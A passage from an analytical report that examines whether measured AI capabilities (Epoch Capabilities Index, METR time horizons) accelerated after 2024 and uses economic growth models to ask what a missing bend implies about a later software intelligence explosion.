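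Random deviations may also persist. In a series with a unit root, each random shock permanently moves the level, so the series can drift away from a straight line for years and appear to have a break. AI capability may behave somewhat like this, because companies build new models on earlier ones and an unusually good base model can improve several successors. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists, among the field's major advances, tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trends.

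### How long a speed-up takes to detect

A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size if the change is real. To calculate it, take the same index, which rises 8 points a year, with a release every two months and a scatter of 3 points. After T years at a new rate there are 6T models, and the standard error of the new slope is about:

3 × √12 / (T × √(6T)) ≈ 4.24 / T^1.5

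For a test at the usual 5% level to have 80% power, the true change in slope must be about 2.8 times its standard error. A change of 1.96 standard errors would put only half of the estimates above the significance threshold, and another 0.84 raises that share to 80%. Doubling from 8 to 16 points a year is a change of 8, so T^1.5 must be at least 1.49, which means T must be at least 1.3 years.

| New rate (points a year) | Speed-up | Wait for 80% power |
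|---|---|---|
| 32 | Fourfold | 8 months |
| 16 | Twofold | 16 months |
| 12 | 50% | 25 months |
| 10 | 25% | 39 months |
| 8.8 | 10% | 6 years |

After a year, a 10% speed-up would lift the index only 0.8 points above its old trend, about a quarter of a single model's usual scatter around the trend. If the rate of progress had doubled in January 2025, a test at the end of that year would have had a 47% chance of detecting the change. For a 10% speed-up, the chance would have been about 5%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

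These figures assume that the analyst knows the old slope and the date of the break. If the old slope comes from only two years of data, its standard error is 1.5 points a year. The wait to detect a doubling rises only from 16 to 17 months, but a test for a speed-up of less than about 50% never reaches 80% power because the old trend is too uncertain. If the break date is unknown, the stricter threshold raises the wait for a doubling from 16 to about 19 months. If half of each model's deviation from the trend carries over to the next model, the wait is nearly two years.

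The calculation allows for a jump at the break. An analyst who rules out a jump and knows exactly where the old line ended can detect a doubling of the slope after about ten months, but may mistake a real one-off jump for a steeper slope.

The wait to detect a change falls with the cube root of the number of releases per year, so ten times as many releases would cut it only from 16 to about 7 months. Reducing the scatter helps more, because halving it shortens the wait as much as quadrupling the number of releases.

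### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues used synthetic data containing an acceleration to test how quickly their benchmark-stitching method could detect it. In their main example, capability rises by 0.55 units a year from 2020 and twice as fast from the start of 2027, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. They simulated 30 benchmarks and about 600 models over ten years, scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

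Ho and colleagues gave the method only the resulting scores. From these, it estimated each model's capability, fit a two-segment line with an unknown breakpoint to the leading models, and reported an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a chosen factor. The researchers repeated the test with accelerations of two-, four- and eightfold, several levels of noise, and either all models or only a quarter of them speeding up.

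With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

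The two to three months is shorter than the 16 months calculated above because the simulated data contain about 60 models a year instead of six and have less scatter. In the paper's example values, the scatter equals about one month of normal progress instead of four and a half. With those values, the formula above gives 2.8 months. It also predicts that eight times the noise would make detection take four times as long, close to the 4.1 times found in the simulation.

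The formula and the simulation differ on how the size of an acceleration affects the time needed to detect it. According to the formula, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling. The difference probably arises because the detection rule compares two slopes without accounting for how precisely the data determine them. A slope fitted to a handful of models can easily be twice the earlier one by chance.

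False alarms were common. When Ho and colleagues tested the method on generated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there were a 20% chance that progress had really accelerated, and the method never missed a real case, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time at the average false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method for monitoring, to flag cases for further investigation. Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the paper says that the method "reliably" detects a doubling in two to three months and does not mention the false alarms.

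The simulated noise followed a normal distribution. In the real data, three statistical tests detected a departure from that distribution and a fourth did not. Epoch AI also notes that real accelerations may be gradual. If the index's growth rate rose smoothly from 8 to 16 points a year over two years, the index would be only 2 points above its old trend after the first year, compared with 8 points if the rate had doubled at once.

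### Records, releases and ceilings

A trend can bend because of how analysts collect the data, even if progress is steady.

**Record-setting models.** Many analyses include a model only if it beats every earlier one. The more models companies release, the higher the best score is likely to be, even if average capability stays the same. If scores in a given period have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five models will be about 3.5 points above average and the best of 20 about 5.6. Going from five releases to 20 could therefore raise the record by about 2 points, equal to three months of normal progress on the invented index. An unusually high score can also exclude the ordinary models that follow it, so that progress seems to stall and then resume.

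**More frequent releases.** A graph of the best score to date stays flat between releases, so it falls below the underlying trend. The average gap is 2 points with a release every six months and 0.3 points with monthly releases. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases would therefore make the graph rise 1.7 points more than the trend. To avoid this effect, Epoch AI drew straight lines between records in one version of its data.

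**Benchmark ceilings.** Ho and colleagues assume that a model with capability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D, scores:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The constant α sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1 and capability rises in one-unit steps from three units below the benchmark's difficulty to three above, the scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains grow from 7 to 23 percentage points and then shrink back to 7, although capability rises steadily. Combining benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem, but it remains at the top of the range, where most models score near zero on the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard those tests are.

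**Unreleased models.** Public graphs use release dates, but companies may finish a model long before they release it. A constant delay only shifts the curve to the right, while a delay that grows or shrinks changes its slope. If the delay grew from two months to eight over a year, only six months of progress would appear in that year, and the measured rate would halve. If the delay then fell back to two months over the next year, 18 months of progress would appear in that year. A company that kept its best models for its own research could therefore speed up without the change appearing on a public graph, and a later release could look like a sudden jump.

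### Whether capability has a unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, a more basic objection that applies to all these tests. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but there is no reason to think that a rise from 130 to 140 on the ECI is the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. A scale without equal intervals can rank models, but it can't show whether progress is speeding up, because that would mean a larger improvement in the same amount of time.

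Whether an index shows a bend can depend on its scale. Suppose an index rises 8 points a year until it reaches 130 and 16 points a year after that. A new scale that counts every point above 130 as half a point keeps the models in the same order but shows a steady rise of 8 points a year.

The ECI's intervals depend on an assumed S-shaped formula that converts capability into a benchmark score. Other shapes fit the data about as well. When Ho and colleagues instead used a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. Lewis considers the exact choice of curve a fairly minor problem. He is more concerned that the method requires every benchmark to follow a curve of the same shape, because otherwise it can't separate changes in the models from changes in the benchmarks.

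He applies this to the 2024 bend in several measures. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. He calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, or about twice as sharply without a statistical adjustment that Epoch AI uses. He thinks the apparent acceleration could come from using reasoning tests to measure reasoning models.

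METR's time horizon may have a similar break between two kinds of task. Its easiest tasks are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the others are longer projects. Progress in the raw score speeds up at about 25%, where the short tasks end and the long ones begin. Because errors compound over a long task, steady improvement could look faster once models reach the longer tasks. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon share a flaw, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

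Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI's method is designed to account for benchmarks that separate models more sharply, and it may have done so correctly. He did not refit the index on older and newer benchmarks separately because he expected the smaller datasets to be too noisy. Ho and colleagues refit their index 100 times with some benchmarks randomly left out, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits. This supports their estimate of the average slope but doesn't test whether the slope changed over time.

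He also argues that if capability were proportional to the time horizon in minutes, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. This is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of capability, but it is a weak objection to tests for acceleration, which generally use the logarithm of the time horizon. On that scale, the step is 1.3 doublings.

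Comparing companies should help test for a warped scale, because they reach a given score at different dates. If the scale stretches above 130, each company's trend should bend when its own models pass 130. If progress sped up at a particular date, all the trends should bend at about that date, whatever the companies' scores. The test would be rough, because companies copy one another's methods with a delay.

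Lewis's objection does not apply to estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which compare the compute needed for equally capable models, because compute has a natural unit. Lewis accepts that these estimates give true ratios of efficiency, though they do not show how much more capable a model with ten times the effective compute would be. If the compute needed for a fixed result began to fall faster, that would therefore be a real acceleration on any scale of capability. The same is true of pretraining loss, as long as the claim is only that loss fell faster.

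The argument still limits the claims that capability indexes can support. Lewis grants that people can roughly rank large differences even without a proper unit, so a very large change in the pace of progress could still be recognizable. Ho and colleagues' method gives a 1.95-fold speedup for 2024, but that figure depends on the chosen scale. A bend of that size in a single index is weak evidence until measures with natural units show it too.

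### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because money is a natural unit for economic value. Nordhaus had already used such measures to test for self-accelerating growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017 draft, published in a journal in 2021), he used a growth model to predict how the economy should look as a takeoff approached, then checked the predictions against US data.

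In the model, if computers and software can replace labor easily enough, companies use more and more of them and the share of income going to this capital rises toward 100%. Growth then accelerates because the economy can produce computers and software ever faster. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce in which the technology of this capital improved by 10% a year, and found that growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years.

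The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a version of these tests every month. It uses 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's six and additions such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| Nordhaus's prediction | His result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
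| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Hidden productivity gains show up outside the technology industries | Negative | Dropped: hard to measure |

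Nordhaus derived his predictions from a model before checking them, which protects against choosing a pattern because it is already visible. He also recognized that some signs are more informative than others. Rising productivity growth is the central prediction, but by itself it is weak evidence of the cause because many other things can produce it.

His estimates of timing are less convincing. In his simulation, the acceleration becomes obvious, with growth above 20% a year, once capital receives about 80% of income. He extended the recent rise in capital's share, about half a percentage point a year, and found that the share would reach 80% around 2100. This straight-line forecast assumes that the rise will not accelerate, but that assumption is what is in question.

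The tests also measure acceleration in economic growth rather than in AI research. As the economist Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth in Nordhaus's model speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes. A positive result would therefore not show that AI was speeding up AI research, and research could speed up for some time before it affected national income.

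The Stanford tracker shows how much a test's result depends on the baseline trend. For each indicator, the lab fits a line to data up to 2019, allows for deviations that persist from one period to the next, and simulates the values to expect afterward. The lab counts a value above the 95th percentile of the simulated values as strong evidence of an economic transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

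The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's simulations hold each trend flat at its 2010 level, because the lab wants to count a persistent rise as evidence. An indicator can therefore reach the top category just by continuing to rise at its old rate. The lab reports that both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had continued their historical upward trends. A breakpoint test checks whether the slope has changed, so it might find no change in either series.

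## Did measured AI capabilities speed up between 2020 and 2025?

AI capabilities sped up between 2020 and 2025 on most public measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about twice as fast after a break in 2024 as before it, and METR's time horizon began to double more often. The evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics. The break roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, and it looks larger because the year before it was unusually slow. Pretraining loss shows no matching break, and no public evidence links the speed-up to research done by AI systems.

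### How the two measures work

To cover several years of progress, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to scores from many benchmarks at once. The fit estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks.

Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Scores for older models are less precise. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, a width equal to more than a year of progress at the rate of that time.

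The time horizon measures models against people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

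p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, a model would succeed on 83% of 12-minute tasks and 17% of five-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. It is an average over widely varying tasks. Of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

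### The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI first looked for a break using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and, for each one, fitted two lines that met at that date. The lines fit best with a break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

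Taken alone, this is moderate evidence of a speed-up. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC; lower is better) was 47.0 for the two-segment fit and 50.4 for a single straight line. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-segment fit had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resamples. The 90% intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

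In a later analysis, using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning, rather than searching for a date when the trend changed. The reasoning line, which starts with OpenAI's o1-mini on 12 September 2024, rises by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for the non-reasoning line.

The April break came five months before the first reasoning model was released, and its 90% interval ends in August, still before that release. The requirement that the two segments meet can explain this. A fit with that requirement cannot include a sudden jump, so the steeper segment has to start earlier. The later analysis puts the non-reasoning line at 132.6 and the reasoning line at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line, if extended backward, crosses the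 non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

The slopes differ partly because the two analyses start at different times, and progress before the break was far from steady. The scores in the later dataset give these rates between pairs of record-setting models:

| Period | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
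| February 2024 to February 2025, non-reasoning only | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4.5 | 11 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini | GPT-5 | 15 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 | 15 |

The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore averages a year of almost no progress with a year of rapid progress. Non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in 2024, so reasoning cannot fully explain the break.

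The earlier analysis also covers the period before GPT-4. The record rose by about 13 points a year between GLaM, a Google model from December 2021, and GPT-4, not far below the rate after 2024. This comparison is rough because GLaM's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 89 to 116, but it suggests that the 2024 break was partly a recovery from a pause. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large step that other models took a year to match, or its score may be a little too high. Epoch AI rates the June 2023 version about four points below the March version.

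### The time horizon began doubling faster

METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that take people eight hours or more.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
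|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns. In both columns, the doubling time shortens as the starting date moves later, partly because of the same pause that appears in the ECI. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out this pause and covers only the fast period that followed.

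The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's new tasks cut the estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Those revisions alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Contractors had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

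People who followed the numbers as they came out saw a smaller change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, estimates that the time horizon's doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring the horizon to eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without very large jumps. Epoch AI's two-segment fit to the time horizon shows a similar speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

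The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

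The best models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024. On the original tasks, the record rose from about 9 minutes at the start of the year to 39 minutes with o1 in December, so some of that year's speed-up may be a measurement error. The same flaw makes the pause in 2023 harder to dismiss, because models made no progress where it should have been easiest. The flaw does not explain the horizon's rise from 39 minutes with o1 to 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling about every four months, because human time does track difficulty in that range. However, the interval for Opus 4.5 is very wide, and a value near the bottom of it would imply no speed-up.

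Other checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not test for an error that grows with task length, which might arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors.

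The newest scores are the least certain, because few tasks are still hard enough to test the best models. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting cut recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. Poleg, who charts the corrected data, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, almost the same as before the correction.

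### Epoch AI's test on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for the speed-up in the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and two indexes built for the study. One index combines results on mathematics problems, from school competitions to the research-level FrontierMath. The other uses WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

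For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves: a straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth curves that can bend upward. It used expanding-window validation, the repeated forecasting test described earlier, to rank them by how well they predicted the next six months of releases.

| Measure | Strong evidence of a speed-up? | Best curve |
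|---|---|---|
| ECI | Yes | Separate reasoning and non-reasoning lines |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | Yes | Separate reasoning and non-reasoning lines |
| Mathematics index | Yes | Separate reasoning and non-reasoning lines |
| WeirdML index | No | One straight line |

The "best curve" entries for the first three measures describe how the curves performed across all three together. On any one measure, several of the smooth curves performed about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

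WeirdML may be an exception because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under such limits. But Epoch AI warns that the statistical test had limited power because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Epoch AI also cautions that the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard to improve models in these fields, and a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

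More recent tests support this caution. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a lower level of ability in such work, but METR has no comparable scores from 2023 or 2024 with which to measure how fast it has been improving.

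### A forecast that progress would level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, read the same METR data in almost the opposite way. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If that is right, growth in time horizons, measured in minutes, was already slowing when they published in February 2026.

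Their main model treats capability as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models without reasoning), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the fit, the inflection point for base models falls on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

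This model gives a plausible account of 2024, in which gains from bigger models and more data were fading and a new technology arrived in time to keep the total rising. On this account, progress would continue only as long as new breakthroughs kept coming. Ge and colleagues present the model as a reasonable alternative to exponential growth, and say they did not aim to make a rigorous forecast.

The single S-curve is fitted by measuring errors in minutes, so the last few models almost entirely determine its shape. A 50% error on GPT-4's 5-minute horizon adds about 7 to the total squared error, while a 50% error on the 162-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in the data, adds about 6,600. METR avoids this problem by fitting the logarithm of the horizon. It also considers S-curves a poor choice for these data because tiny changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously.

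Measured horizons soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. The curve's inflection point is in June 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 100 minutes. An S-curve is at half its final height at its inflection point, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper's data did not include that model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as the new tasks raised GPT-5's score, would bring it only to 310 minutes, just below the interval's lower bound of 318 minutes.

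The two-part model is harder to rule out. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onward, it would have reached about three and a half hours in February 2026 and six hours in July, when the forecast begins to flatten. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already twice the July figure, although its interval extends slightly below six hours. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a plateau above that level would have been hard to see.

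The ECI is a second measure of progress around the predicted inflection. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no later model in Epoch AI's data through mid-August beat it. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the best of those later models, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, was still within the 90% range of Epoch AI's straight-line forecast, and two months without a record is short compared with the eleven months after GPT-4. By November, METR had added much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

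The model also matches later evidence on base models poorly. It shows their improvement slowing from late 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before. Two S-curves fitted to 15 models could not have predicted that change. The model's conditional claim, that progress would slow without new methods, is still untested because developers kept finding new methods.

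### What changed in 2024

Within a few months, developers started using much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and companies used more computation for each answer (inference compute). Epoch AI says that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models does not separate these three changes.

These changes reinforce each other. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to check its work and try another approach when the first one fails, and longer reasoning lets it do more of this, using more compute per answer. The switch to this method could have produced the jump in the data. The steeper line that followed could come from developers increasing the compute for both reinforcement learning and reasoning from a low starting point. In that case, the line would flatten once reinforcement learning took up a large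 share of their compute.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a nearly controlled comparison. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, built on the same pretrained base. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more training compute in total. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3. Non-reasoning models took about a year on average to gain that much. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that using the extra compute for pretraining instead would have lowered the reducible loss by only about 3%.

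The gain in time horizon was smaller, from 18 to 27 minutes, and the intervals overlap. R1 also had both reinforcement learning and longer answers, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Training after pretraining could have sped up capability gains without bending the loss curves. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share the same pretraining, so the difference between them cannot appear in a curve of pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same pretraining loss, but o3's ECI score is about 18 points higher. OpenAI's losses fell along one straight line from 2022 until early 2026, with no break in 2024. Reasoning doesn't explain the gains that non-reasoning models made in 2024, but better data and more reinforcement learning could have raised their scores with little or no effect on pretraining loss.

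Self-acceleration is a poor explanation for the 2024 break, mainly because of the timing. On METR's original tasks, no public model had a horizon above ten minutes until June 2024, and the research behind the first reasoning models had to start before then. AI probably contributed something, since companies had somewhat better models internally and used AI to write code and produce training data. But a system that fails half the time on ten-minute tasks is unlikely to have doubled the pace of a research laboratory. The companies' own publications describe human researchers developing a new training method, which is enough to explain the break.

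The trend after the break also suggests that there was no strong feedback loop. Such a loop would have kept raising the rate, but the ECI record rose by about 15 points a year both in the eleven months before GPT-5 and in the ten months after it. A slow acceleration is still possible, because smooth curves fit single measures nearly as well as a break does, and the public index could miss an acceleration inside a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that possibility using internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

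## How much does a missing bend tell us about a later takeoff?

No public measurement from 2020 to 2025 shows progress speeding up because AI systems were doing AI research. This is only weak evidence against a later takeoff, because progress can look steady until AI does a large share of the research, whether or not a takeoff follows. The evidence is stronger if a takeoff should already have been visible, which is why much of the disagreement is about when a bend should have appeared.

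### The growth model

Most recent models of self-accelerating AI progress build on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains and extends. In Jones's model, the growth rate of efficiency A depends on the research input R, which is the amount of research work at the time, and on how far efficiency has already come:

growth rate of A = k · R^p · A^(−q)

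The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent p measures how much a larger research input helps. If p were 1, doubling the research input would double the growth rate. But p is normally below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent q measures how fast improvements get harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". If q is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 24% if the research input stays the same.

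As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If better methods also reduce the compute needed to run AI systems, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(p−q). This rate rises over time only if p is larger than q, which means r = p/q is greater than 1.

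Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers the following doublings take.

| | AI researchers | Papers needed, r about 0.6 | Months | Papers needed, r about 1.7 | Months |
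|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second doubling | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third doubling | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the growing workforce can't keep up and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, improvements still get harder to find, but progress speeds up and the formula reaches infinity after eight months.

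Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. If full automation shortened the first doubling of efficiency to one month and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would grow about 30-fold in under a year before the slowdown became severe. That could count as a takeoff under this report's definition, although it would not sustain itself.

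The standard formula reaches infinity at a finite date partly because it assumes that feedback is instantaneous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a generation time, the time between one AI system and its improved successor. If the generation time stays fixed, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, four six-month generations with improvements of twofold, threefold, fourfold and fivefold give a 120-fold improvement after two years. A real takeoff could therefore bend upward more gently than the standard formula suggests, which would make its early stages harder to recognize.

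### A straight line is compatible with any r

While humans do the research, the growth model gives a steady trend if the rising research input exactly offsets the rising difficulty. This requires p times the growth rate of R to equal q times the growth rate of A, so:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Suppose that efficiency triples every year in two fields, while research input doubles each year in the first and grows fivefold each year in the second. Then r is 1.6 in the first field and 0.7 in the second. Their efficiency graphs are identical straight lines, but after full automation progress would accelerate in the first field and slow down in the second.

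We can therefore infer almost nothing about r from the absence of a bend before automation. The useful information is how much research it took to keep the line straight, which a graph of efficiency does not show.

The formula also shows how sensitive r is to uncertain data. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from roughly twofold to tenfold. The table gives the r implied by different combinations of growth in efficiency and research input.

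| Yearly growth in efficiency | Research input doubles | Research input triples | Research input grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle of this range. They assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, which puts r at exactly 1, the boundary between the two outcomes. They calculate growth in research input as a weighted average of growth in staff and growth in compute for experiments. They do not know how companies divide their spending between the two, but the weights hardly affect the average because the paper assumes that staff and compute grow at about the same rate.

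### Estimates from other kinds of software

Forethought collected estimates of r from several fields, mostly calculated by Epoch AI. Its main example is image recognition, where researchers have measured efficiency gains for over a decade.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
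| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last estimate is especially rough. It divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States. Most programmers and graduates don't work on faster algorithms, so their numbers may be a poor measure of the research input.

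The estimate for image recognition has the same problem in a milder form. It measures research input by the number of researchers in the field, although their average skill may have changed. It also measures the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends on how many automated researchers the available chips can run.

Forethought then adjusts for gains that these measurements miss. Fine-tuning and better ways of using a finished model multiply the benefit of better training, and counting them might double r. New capabilities might double it again, giving a best guess of about 1 to 4. However, researchers made all the measured gains while their computing power was growing, so Forethought lowers its estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is held fixed.

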